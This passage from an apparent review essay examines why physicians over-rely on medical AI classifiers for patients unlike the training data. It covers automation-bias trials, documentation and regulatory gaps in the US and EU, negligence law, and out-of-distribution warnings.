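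Adult-trained models are not generally the safer choice. In seizure detection, the adult-trained model lost less performance than the child-trained one with 12-second clips but twice as much with 60-second clips, although the patients came from the same two hospitals. In imaging, a model trained on adults can be excellent for a 15-year-old and useless for a baby. One of the lung-outlining models in the review did at least as well on older children when trained on adults as when trained on children (Dice scores of 0.98 and 0.97), but for children under two, training on children made a large difference. The lungs have nearly reached their adult shape by age 15, so for that task a 15-year-old is close to the adult training population.

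## Why physicians rely on a classifier where it is weak

A physician in an adult clinic would probably be suspicious of a pneumonia classifier's labels if they knew it had been trained only on data from children, but often they don't know, or they know and follow the label anyway. Even a reasonably careful physician can do either, because everyday use gives physicians good reasons to trust a classifier for typical patients and few chances to find out when they shouldn't.

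### How trust spreads to unusual patients

Trust in a classifier often begins with its stated accuracy. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how accuracy figures affect trust in large randomized experiments on lay people. They asked participants how much they trusted a model and counted how often participants changed their own predictions to match the model's. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, summarize the result as showing that both stated and observed accuracy can affect trust. A stated accuracy of 92% usually comes without a description of the patients it applies to, so it can raise a physician's trust as much for a child as for an adult.

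The physician's experience seems to confirm the overall accuracy figure. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of typical patients and 60% of an unusual group that makes up 5% of a clinic's patients. Among the first 100 patients, the physician can expect about seven errors, five among the 95 typical patients and two among the five unusual ones. Remembering about seven errors in a hundred gives the physician a fair idea of the average. The physician would have to tally errors by group to notice that two of the seven came from a group of only five, and five patients would be too few to prove that the classifier is less accurate for that group.

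This assumes that the physician learns of every error, which seldom happens. Flagged patients usually have more tests, which expose false alarms, but cleared patients may go home and never return. Suppose the classifier finds 90 of every 100 pneumonia cases in typical patients and 60 in the unusual group, and the physician hears about only a quarter of the missed cases. The classifier will then appear to find 97% of cases in typical patients (90 out of 92.5) and 86% in the unusual group (60 out of 70), so the physician sees a gap of about 12 points when the real gap is 30.

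Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found in three randomized experiments that people without feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This rule is sensible if the model is about equally good on all cases, but the cases a physician feels sure about are likely to be typical ones, and the classifier has probably seen many of those. The physician therefore learns little from this agreement about how well the classifier does on unusual patients, for whom advice would be most welcome.

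Nothing in the output shows that anything has changed. A physician who consults a colleague about an unusual patient may hear hesitation, and can ask how many such patients the colleague has treated. Funer (2022) argues in *The Deception of Certainty* that people can assess an expert this way even when they can't follow the technical details, by asking about the evidence and checking whether the answers are consistent. A physician can't question a classifier that displays only a label and a score, and the display has the same format for a child from Guangzhou and an adult.

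### Reading a confidence score as a success rate

The confidence score can add to physicians' reliance on a classifier where it is weak. If a classifier shows "pneumonia, 98%", a physician may take this as a 98% chance that the label is right. That would be correct only if the score were well calibrated for patients like the one at hand.

In the earlier dengue example, a model trained on data from children gave a 10% risk to a 15-year-old and a 98% risk to a 60-year-old with the same blood counts. A physician who read the scores as success rates would be 90% sure that the teenager didn't have dengue and 98% sure that the 60-year-old did. The physician would then be more confident about the 60-year-old, even though the model was trained only on children.

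An ordinary classifier applies the same formula to everyone, so a high score doesn't show that its training data included similar patients. A physician might rely on the score anyway, assuming that the software lowers it when a patient is unusual. If a 92% accuracy and a 98% score are both based on data from children, they aren't two independent reasons to trust the result for an adult, though the physician may find it reassuring that both are high.

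### Automation bias in hospital clinicians

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without checking it. It can lead a physician to prescribe antibiotics because a classifier wrongly flagged pneumonia (an error of commission), or not to look for pneumonia because the classifier raised no flag (an error of omission).

Anyone who takes generally good advice will sometimes be misled, so following a wrong output doesn't prove bias. Researchers therefore compare people's accuracy when they see a wrong output with their accuracy when they see no output. If accuracy is lower with the wrong output, the output has led some people away from correct answers they would have reached on their own.

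Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan made this comparison in a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have more than one of these.

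Each clinician saw nine vignettes. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, the first two came without AI predictions, the next six came with them, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah, the researchers deliberately biased the model about one of the three diagnoses in three of the six AI vignettes. One version always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

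In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with the heat map. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. The vignettes without AI came first, but tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall, because accuracy rose on the later vignettes with an unbiased model.

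The heat maps gave little protection against the biased model. For patients over 80, they highlighted signs such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. To recognize the error, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realize that thin bones indicate age, and conclude that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. A physician would have to reason in much the same way to detect that a classifier trained on children was using age as a shortcut.

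Explanations may add little even when the AI's predictions help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on explanations for clinicians, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

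The *JAMA* results also suggest how a hospital could miss the harm. Suppose a model is biased for a tenth of the patients, and clinicians respond as they did in the study. Their average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points (0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3), even though their accuracy for that tenth would fall by 11.3 points. The average would not fall until the model was biased for about a fifth of the patients.

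These figures are only a rough guide to practice. The researchers designed the biased predictions to be wrong in a consistent way, and the clinicians were answering a survey. With a real patient, they might have taken more care or been too busy to question the model.

### Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong

One possible remedy is selective prediction, in which the software withholds a prediction when it is likely to be wrong and notifies the physician. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians, including 191 physicians, using 45 cases of respiratory failure and the same three diagnoses. The clinicians had to decide which diagnoses were likely and which treatments to give: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

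1. Each clinician first treated three patients without any AI.
2. The researchers then assigned 125 clinicians at random to see every prediction, and 134 to a version that could withhold some of them.
3. Each clinician treated six more patients. For three of these, the model had at least one prediction that the software would withhold.
4. Where the second group's software withheld a prediction, it displayed the message "the model defers to you". The clinicians had already confirmed that they understood this message to express no opinion about the patient.

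The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions the software would withhold, an advantage it could not have in a hospital. It withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones (about 11% of those withheld). The table gives the results for the conditions whose predictions the software withheld from the second group.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without having the condition | Not treated despite having it |
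|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. This increase was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The fall in accuracy may also be smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers estimated each measure with a separate statistical model, and error rates of 41% and 42% would ordinarily imply an accuracy of 58% or 59%.

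Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed otherwise. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other diagnoses. If the software showed "heart failure: likely" and deferred on pneumonia, a clinician might settle on heart failure and forget that the patient could have both.

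Withholding wrong predictions helped physicians less than it helped nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Wrong predictions lowered physicians' accuracy by 10 points, and withholding them recovered 2. The other clinicians lost 18 points and recovered 13. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before recovered all 9 points they had lost. However, the study wasn't large enough to compare these groups reliably, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

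Jabbour and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely. Their main registered outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which showed trends similar to those in the treatment decisions. Every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so the comparison with that baseline is less reliable than the comparison between the two randomized groups.

### Reliance on unfamiliar cases

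In these studies, clinicians saw errors that the researchers had planted or selected. A physician using a classifier trained on children for an adult patient faces a different problem, because the patient is unlike the training data and the classifier may or may not be wrong. Two experiments from 2021, neither of which tested physicians, examined how people respond to such cases and reached opposite results.

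In *You’d Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes. People relied on the model more for cases that differed from its training data, although it performed worse on them. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) calls this result surprising.

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 lay people online for each of three tasks. In the first two, participants used records of criminal defendants to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial or would reoffend within two years. The researchers trained the AI for these tasks only on defendants above a certain age, then tested it on younger defendants as well. In the third task, participants identified a person's profession from a short biography, using an AI trained only on the longer ones. Each participant judged ten cases similar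 to the AI's training data and ten that were different.

| Task | Cases | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | aged 25 or over (familiar) | 68.4% | 60.9% |
| | under 25 (unfamiliar) | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | aged 26 or over (familiar) | 65.5% | 60.0% |
| | under 26 (unfamiliar) | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | longer biography (familiar) | 84.1% | 63.5% |
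| | shorter biography (unfamiliar) | 76.6% | 68.4% |

In the two tasks about defendants, people's answers matched the AI's less often for the younger defendants, by about ten points. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people recognized where the AI was more likely to be wrong. But agreement also fell among participants who never saw the AI's predictions, which weakens that evidence. Those participants had no advice to distrust, so they must have judged young defendants differently from the model. In the reoffending task, two of the three groups that saw predictions showed no significant fall in agreement.

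In the profession task, people agreed with the AI slightly more often on the unfamiliar cases, but the difference was small and mostly not significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shorter biographies left people unsure, so they relied on the AI. This is plausible, but people working alone were more accurate on the shorter biographies.

If people do turn to a model when they feel unsure, the risk is greatest for patients who are unusual for both the physician and the classifier. A specialist in adult lung disease may notice when a classifier trained on children makes a mistake about an adult. But a general physician whose patient has a rare disease may have no firm opinion to compare with the classifier's output, and the classifier may have been trained on very few such patients.

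Some participants could alter a defendant's age or record and watch the AI's prediction change. This made them more likely to find its help useful in the two tasks about defendants, but no better at rejecting its wrong predictions.

Collins, in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, criticizes such work for weak theory, samples that are too small and very little preregistration, and found that fewer than 10% of the papers made their data openly available. Liu and colleagues calculated in advance how many participants they needed, so sample size isn't the main worry in their study. It is less clear how closely online workers judging defendants resemble physicians judging patients.

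### Overriding a classifier that is right

Liu and colleagues also found the opposite error, which researchers call under-reliance. On the familiar cases, every group of participants was less accurate than the AI alone in all three tasks. People who saw the AI's prediction of a person's profession did better than those who didn't, but would have done even better by copying every prediction.

The evidence about clinicians is less direct. In the *JAMA* study, a reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. They may have overridden some correct predictions, or the model may mostly have been right about patients they would have diagnosed correctly without it.

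General distrust of a classifier does not solve the problem, as an example shows. The classifier described earlier was right for 95% of 900 children and 60% of 100 older patients. Suppose a physician working alone would be right for 85% of the children and 80% of the older patients.

| Policy | Correct among 900 children | Correct among 100 older patients | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the classifier | 855 | 60 | 915 |
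| Never follow it | 765 | 80 | 845 |
| Follow it for children only | 855 | 80 | 935 |

A physician who ignored the classifier altogether would mislabel 20 fewer older patients but 90 more children. The example also helps explain why blanket trust is so persistent. A hospital that compared the first two policies would find that following the classifier was better by seven percentage points, and might encourage its physicians to override it less often. The third policy is the best, but the hospital would discover this only if it examined older patients separately.

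People do not always defer to machines. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers found no automation bias among people who classified degraded images with an AI's help. In a study of a risk score used to screen child welfare cases, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, staff made better decisions when they could consider other information and override the score. According to the summary, this is more feasible when staff have experience making such decisions without an automated system. Many physicians have that experience today, but those who train with a classifier always at hand may have less.

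### What selective reliance requires

The aim is for physicians to follow a classifier for some patients and not for others. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) calls this appropriate reliance, which means relying on an AI system in cases where it is at least as capable as the person using it, and on oneself where it is less capable. General trust in the system is a poor substitute for judging each case. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a Japanese trial with 22 physicians, half of them received an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each of 16 vignettes. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the system, yes or no. The list included the correct diagnosis for only eight vignettes, so a physician who trusted it every time, or never, would have been wrong to do so for half of them.

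Physicians don't have to choose between obeying a flag and ignoring it. They can treat it as evidence and give it a weight. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the share of diseased patients flagged divided by the share of healthy patients flagged:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The odds of disease after the flag are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a physician examines a patient and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, which is odds of 0.43.

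- In a group where sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds rise to 3.86, a probability of 79%.
- In a group where both are 60%, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The odds rise to 0.64, a probability of 39%.

The same flag should almost settle the matter for one patient and hardly change the physician's mind about the other. (This assumes that the physician's 30% rests on evidence the classifier didn't use, such as the patient's history. If both have judged the same X-ray, the flag adds less.)

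Perhaps nobody has measured the ratio for adults with a classifier trained on children. The calculation still shows that, if the physician would treat at a probability of 50%, treating because of the flag is justified only if the physician believes the classifier flags adults with pneumonia at least 2.3 times as often as adults without it.

To rely on the classifier selectively, a physician therefore needs to know how it performs for a particular kind of patient and recognize when a patient is of that kind. The physician also needs a fair idea of how well they would do alone, and an opinion formed without the classifier to compare with its output. To learn from experience, they would need feedback that includes patients who were cleared, and records that separate unusual patients from the rest.

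Few experiments have tested whether better information would help. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes an online study in which potential users of health apps saw a score based on how closely the new data resembled the training data. When the score was low, they trusted the result less, as the researchers hoped, but were also less willing to make a medical decision. The clinicians who missed more treatments when the software deferred may have reacted similarly, taking the deferral as a warning and becoming less willing to act.

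*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment in which some participants saw the algorithm's performance figures. The algorithm's advice was correct in every case, so the study could not test whether such figures help people reject wrong advice. Neither this experiment nor the 2025 study of withheld predictions gave physicians a classifier's measured accuracy for the patient's own subgroup, so neither shows how physicians would use it.

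## What the documentation discloses, and what a physician can be expected to know

A physician who wants to rely on a classifier for some patients and not for others needs to know which patients its developers tested it on. The display usually shows only a label and a score, so the physician, or someone else at the hospital, has to look in the documentation. Five kinds of document could reveal a mismatch between the patient at hand and the patients tested.

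| Document | Usual author | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | manufacturer | the condition, the type of test and sometimes the patients' ages |
| Instructions for use | manufacturer | warnings, limits and patients to exclude |
| Regulator's public summary | manufacturer or regulator | how the manufacturer tested the device, and on whom |
| Model card | developer | a short, standardized account of the data, the results and unsuitable uses |
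| Validation paper | researchers | the fullest description of the patients and the results |

An intended-use statement describes the patients for whom the classifier may be used. The developer may not have trained or tested it on such patients, so a physician needs to check both the statement and which patients were included in training and testing.

### The details that reveal a mismatch

For the physician with the adult patient, the most useful detail is the age range in numbers, because a word such as "pediatric" is imprecise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts everyone under 22 as pediatric when it regulates devices. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found 116 AI devices whose indications included patients under 22, but 74 of these were for people aged 18 or over. Researchers also use the word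 loosely. Two of the lung nodule studies that Laborie and colleagues reviewed have "pediatric" in their titles, but neither accepted anyone under 12.

An age range means little without the number of patients at each age. MedSAM, a general model for outlining structures in medical images, was trained on 26 public datasets, which Hua and colleagues estimate contain 14 children among 8,508 patients. Its developers could truthfully say that the training data included children, even though children made up fewer than two in a thousand patients.

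Exclusions can matter as much as age. One pneumonia study in the review by Laborie and colleagues left out images with two or more external devices, such as tubes or cables, over the lungs, so its results are a poor guide for a child in intensive care, who may have several. Dates and sites matter because diseases and equipment change. For example, none of the Guangzhou images can show Covid pneumonia, because Kermany and colleagues published their network in 2018.

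A physician can learn a lot from a few such facts. Researchers tested AI-Thyroid on 150 consecutive patients under 18 at two institutions. All had nodules of at least 5 millimetres, a needle biopsy and a definite diagnosis. A 15-year-old with an 8-millimetre nodule who is about to have a biopsy resembles these patients, but a child with a 3-millimetre nodule found by chance does not.

A summary can also leave out most of what a physician needs. Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* summarizes a research model, published by Liang and colleagues in 2019, that diagnoses a range of childhood diseases from electronic health records.

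| What a physician needs to know | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| Which patients? | children, with no age range |
| Where and when? | nothing |
| Which patients did the developers exclude? | nothing |
| What counted as the correct diagnosis? | the attending physician's initial diagnosis |
| How accurate is the model? | comparable to experienced pediatricians |

The model's research paper contains more detail, but a busy physician may see only a summary like this one. A physician can tell from the summary that an adult is outside the training population, but not whether to trust the model more for a ten-year-old than for a baby. The summary also shows that "accurate" partly means agreeing with another doctor's first impression.

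Mishra notes that the developers can provide separate accuracy figures for each organ system and for specific diseases, and recommends that physicians use the narrowest class that has a figure. This is Reichenbach's rule, and it works well for a child with a suspected respiratory disease. It doesn't work well for a patient whose age is the unusual feature, because the summary contains no figures by age.

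### How often patients' ages are missing

In *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), Brewster, Nagy and colleagues examined FDA documents for 876 AI devices that reached the US market by March 2024. Laborie and colleagues, citing this study, report that of the 149 devices labelled for children, 28 had validation data that included children and 22 had data only from adults, with no information for the other 99.

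The original study supports a slightly more cautious reading. The 28 devices are those whose manufacturers reported testing on children, and some manufacturers of the other 99 may have done so without reporting it. The true share could be anywhere from 19% (28 of 149) to 85% (127 of 149). Four of the 99 came with some information about age, but not enough to tell whether any patient was under 18. For example, a mean age of 40 years with a standard deviation of 15 could describe a group with several teenagers or with none.

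Poor reporting extends beyond devices for children. Brewster and colleagues found information about the ages of the validation patients for only 242 of the 876 devices, or 28%. The documents explicitly limited 292 devices to adults, and those for 435 didn't mention children.

Zapotoczny and colleagues examined 948 intended-use statements and found that 565 had no information about age. Only 22 gave both a minimum and a maximum age in numbers, and many of the rest used phrases such as "18 years and older" or "adult patients". A maximum age would be the clearest warning to a physician that an adult is too old for a classifier. However, they found only five distinct devices intended exclusively for children, so among authorized devices, the use of children's software on adults is probably much rarer than the use of adult software on children.

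Published counts of devices for children vary widely because researchers define them differently. Brewster and colleagues counted 149, or 17% of devices, while Zapotoczny and colleagues counted 42, or 4.4%. The second team categorized another 102 devices separately because their labels mentioned all ages, or adults and children generally, without a specific range. Including these would bring its total to 144, so the two teams probably disagree mostly about whether a phrase like "patients of all ages" is specific enough. Such a phrase is usually too vague for a physician, and none of the 102 devices had a clinical trial number that would let a reader check whether the manufacturer had tested it on children.

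Both studies relied on public FDA documents, and manufacturers may disclose more elsewhere. Research papers are not a dependable alternative. Hua and colleagues examined 46 papers from a medical imaging conference and found that 39 did not report patients' ages. Eight of the datasets they reviewed were assembled from older ones that recorded ages, but the people who assembled them left the ages out.

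### Binding rules and voluntary standards

Some of these gaps are breaches of good practice and some would be breaches of law, depending on the document and the country.

| Rule or standard | Who should follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US device-labelling regulations | device manufacturers | binding, but without instructions on patients' ages |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | device manufacturers | advice |
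| US "source attribute" requirements | developers of certified health-record software | binding until December 28, 2026 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | device manufacturers | binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | providers of high-risk AI systems | binding for medical devices from August 2, 2028 |
| TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI | researchers | advice, though a journal may insist on it |

About 97% of the devices Brewster and colleagues studied reached the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They note that manufacturers don't have to say whether their tests included children. According to Zapotoczny and colleagues, the regulations on device labels contain no instructions about age, unlike those on drug labels, which cover pediatric use.

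FDA guidance fills part of this gap. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that manufacturers describe their training and test data in the labelling, and suggested a model card as one way to do so. Such guidance reflects the agency's current thinking, but manufacturers may take another approach.

A separate US rule, known as HTI-1, required something close to a model card for the software that holds patients' health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification program for such software, and the rule revised the program's criteria for tools that support medical decisions (ONC, 2024). Although certification is voluntary, National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

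The rule applied to tools that learn from training data and produce a prediction or classification, a definition that would cover the pneumonia classifier. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers of certified software didn't have to offer such tools, but those who did had to give users information about them. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the required items, called source attributes, which included the intended use, uses outside the tool's scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. These had to be in plain language and accessible from within the software. The physician could have learned from an accurate "out of scope" entry that the classifier was not for adults. But the duty applied to developers of record software, so it did not cover an X-ray program that a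 hospital bought separately.

These requirements will have lasted just under two years. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply, and in December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish them. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the required information to a nutrition label.

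ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts but kept this one. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes all source-attribute requirements effective December 28. Developers may still have to disclose this information under customer contracts, FDA requirements or nondiscrimination laws, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

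ONC's doubt about the information's usefulness is reasonable, since few experiments have tested whether it helps physicians reject wrong outputs. But two years was a short time to demonstrate a benefit. The information can also help a hospital choose software, even if physicians never open it while treating a patient.

The European Union is moving in the opposite direction, though slowly. Its Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to specify the target patient groups in the instructions for use. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that Article 13 requires the instructions to state a system's expected accuracy, how the provider tested it and any conditions that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must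 also describe the system's performance for specific groups of people and its training and test data.

Most of the Act's obligations were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by safety legislation, including medical devices. Until then, a physician in the EU cannot count on Article 13 to obtain a classifier's accuracy in a particular age group. The phrase "where appropriate" may also make it debatable when a provider must supply that figure.

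The main reporting standards for research papers are checklists. TRIPOD+AI (2024) has 27 items for studies that develop or test prediction models, and STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under both, researchers should report who was eligible, where and when they collected the data, and what the patients were like. A paper can meet every item and still describe an unsuitable group of patients, but good reporting at least lets readers see the problem. Laborie and colleagues judged most of the studies in their review to be at high risk of bias in how they selected patients, often because the data came from a single hospital or covered a narrow range of ages.

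### General-purpose language models

Physicians can also ask medical questions of general-purpose language models, such as the three that Haupt and colleagues tested on chest X-rays. Zapotoczny and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the FDA had not authorized any device based on a large language model or published expectations specific to the clinical use of these models. A physician who uses one for a diagnosis therefore has no FDA-reviewed intended-use statement to consult.

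The developers of these models disclose little about their training data. Even a complete list of sources would not describe a training population, because a model may have learned about pneumonia from textbooks, research articles and websites, as well as from any patient records or images. It would be hard to count how many adults those sources represent. MedSAM is a narrower model built on known public datasets, but even there Hua and colleagues found no information on the distribution of ages.

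A physician therefore can't judge such a model by comparing the patient with its training population. The remaining evidence comes from tests on patients whose ages, diagnoses and circumstances the researchers describe. Those results may not hold, because the output can change with the wording of the question or when the developer updates the model. A validation paper that doesn't identify the version and the exact instructions leaves out information a physician needs to apply its results.

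### When a physician is to blame for not knowing

A physician who harms a patient by trusting a classifier outside its range may not have known its limits. Philosophers commonly hold that people are to blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Mishra applies this to a physician who uses the pediatrics classifier on an older patient and assumes its average accuracy holds for that patient. The physician's ignorance is an excuse unless the physician is to blame for it.

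One common way to decide this is to look for an earlier failure, such as skipping a training session on the classifier. Philosophers call such a failure a benighting act, but they disagree about when the physician is to blame for it. Some say people are to blame only if they knowingly did wrong at some point. That would excuse almost everyone, since few physicians skip a training session believing that a patient will suffer for it. Others hold that ignorance is blameworthy if it results from a vice such as overconfidence, laziness or lack of curiosity, even if the person didn't notice the vice's influence.

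Mishra prefers to ask whether the physician could reasonably have foreseen the harm. This is close to the legal test for medical negligence, and it avoids tracing blame back indefinitely. If a hospital has explained to a physician that average accuracy may not apply to an individual patient, and how to find a better figure, the physician has little excuse for ignoring the advice. Physicians who would have to work out the statistics alone deserve less blame, because medical training doesn't cover that task.

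On this view, what a physician can be expected to know depends heavily on the documentation. If the instructions limit the pneumonia classifier to patients under 18, a physician who uses it on an adult without reading them is probably at fault. If the age range appears only in a research paper that the hospital never circulated, the hospital bears much of the responsibility. If the developer disclosed no ages anywhere, the physician can't be blamed for not knowing them. But a physician can notice that the ages are missing, and their absence doesn't justify assuming that adults were included.

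Some mistakes are harder to judge. Mishra imagines a physician who is about as accurate as the classifier and disagrees with it. The physician treats the patient according to their own diagnosis, without considering how much weight the disagreement deserves, and turns out to be wrong. Not considering this seems careless, but the experts on how to weigh such disagreements are philosophers who study knowledge, not physicians. Some hold that people should become less confident when an equally reliable source disagrees, and others that they may remain as confident as before. Mishra suggests that researchers could instead test different policies to see which produces the most correct diagnoses.

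Reading the documentation may also not be enough to justify using a result. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts the view that thorough validation is sufficient with the view that physicians also need an explanation of each output. Holm accepts that validation can give a physician good reason to think a system is right. But if a system recommends a double mastectomy, the patient will want to know why that is better than the alternatives, and the system's record of accuracy doesn't explain why.

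Both views lead to the same practical conclusion for the adult patient. The defenders of validation quoted by Holm want it to cover as many different populations as possible, and tests on children alone don't do that. An explanation might help the physician discuss the result with the patient, but a heat map doesn't show who was in the training data.

### Negligence in using a classifier

Berz considers how English law would treat these cases. Under the Bolam test (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Since Bolitho (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis. Physicians would normally be acting reasonably if they relied on a tool recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance on treatments and technologies in England. That justification weakens if they use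 the tool beyond its intended scope. Berz adds that using the tool could also be negligent if nobody had validated it for the patient's group.

Berz argues that if a system is known to be less reliable for a particular group, a physician may have to tell patients in that group about the higher risk of misdiagnosis. That duty may not apply if nobody has tested the system on the group and no weakness is known. This creates an awkward incentive not to test, because a developer who never tests a classifier on adults never produces a finding that a physician would have to disclose.

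Courts can respond to missing evidence by treating the other side's evidence more favourably. The court did this for an employee in Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co, where the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments. Berz suggests that courts could reason similarly when someone using an AI system fails to keep the records that would show what went wrong. The argument is stronger when there was a legal duty to create or keep the evidence, so it may not help much with missing subgroup tests unless a law requires them. The AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months, but these logs record how a system was used and can't replace a test on adults.

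### Negligence in declining to follow one

A physician might also face a claim for ignoring a classifier that was right. Berz cites Froomkin and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law will require their use in some areas of medicine. The argument has some force, since English courts have already been willing to question a doctor's failure to use available diagnostic technology, even where the chance of serious harm was small. Berz also cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of the doctors.

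Berz replies that an AI's better average performance does not oblige doctors to defer to it. In that study, about 15% of doctors did at least as well as the AI, and a rule requiring all doctors to follow it could make those doctors' diagnoses worse. To show negligence, a patient would need evidence that the system was better in this case, for this patient and compared with this doctor. Systems rarely come with such figures. Berz also warns that judging care by averages could benefit most patients at the expense of groups poorly represented in the training data. The earlier example of 900 children and 100 older patients shows how this could happen.

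Berz therefore proposes that physicians should have a duty to follow an AI system's advice only if the use is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE has endorsed the system, and the physician can understand in clinical terms why it produced its output. A physician who then departs from the advice should have to explain why. Evidence that the patient falls outside the group the developers designed the system for would be a good explanation, but general unease about computers would not.

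Requiring an understandable output may protect patients less than Berz hopes. In the *JAMA* study, heat maps did little to help clinicians resist a biased model. A clear statement of the ages in the training and test data might help the adult patient more, because it could show the physician, before any output appeared, that the classifier was unsuitable.

Berz's conditions are a proposal, and courts may develop the law differently. Berz concludes that doctors in England currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. A physician who declines to use the child-trained classifier on an adult would have an especially strong defence, since even Berz's proposed duty would not apply to a system unsuited to the patient. The defence would be weaker if the physician dismissed a well-validated and endorsed classifier's flag in a child without giving a reason. In either case, Berz advises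 recording the output and why the physician accepted or rejected it.

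## Software that warns when a patient is unlike the training data

A hospital may know from the documentation that a classifier was trained only on data from children, but a busy physician may not think of this while looking at an adult's X-ray. Software can automatically compare every patient with the training data. Flagging inputs unlike that data is called out-of-distribution detection. Related methods estimate how uncertain a prediction is, or withhold it. The table lists these methods roughly in order of how much they need.

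| Method | What it needs | What it computes | What the clinician could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input limit | the patient's age and a permitted range | whether the age is in the range | "Not for patients aged 18 or over" |
| Distance | the training data, or a summary of it | how far the patient is from earlier patients | a warning that the image is unusual |
| Disagreement | several trained models | how much their predictions differ | a risk with a margin, such as 65% ± 15 |
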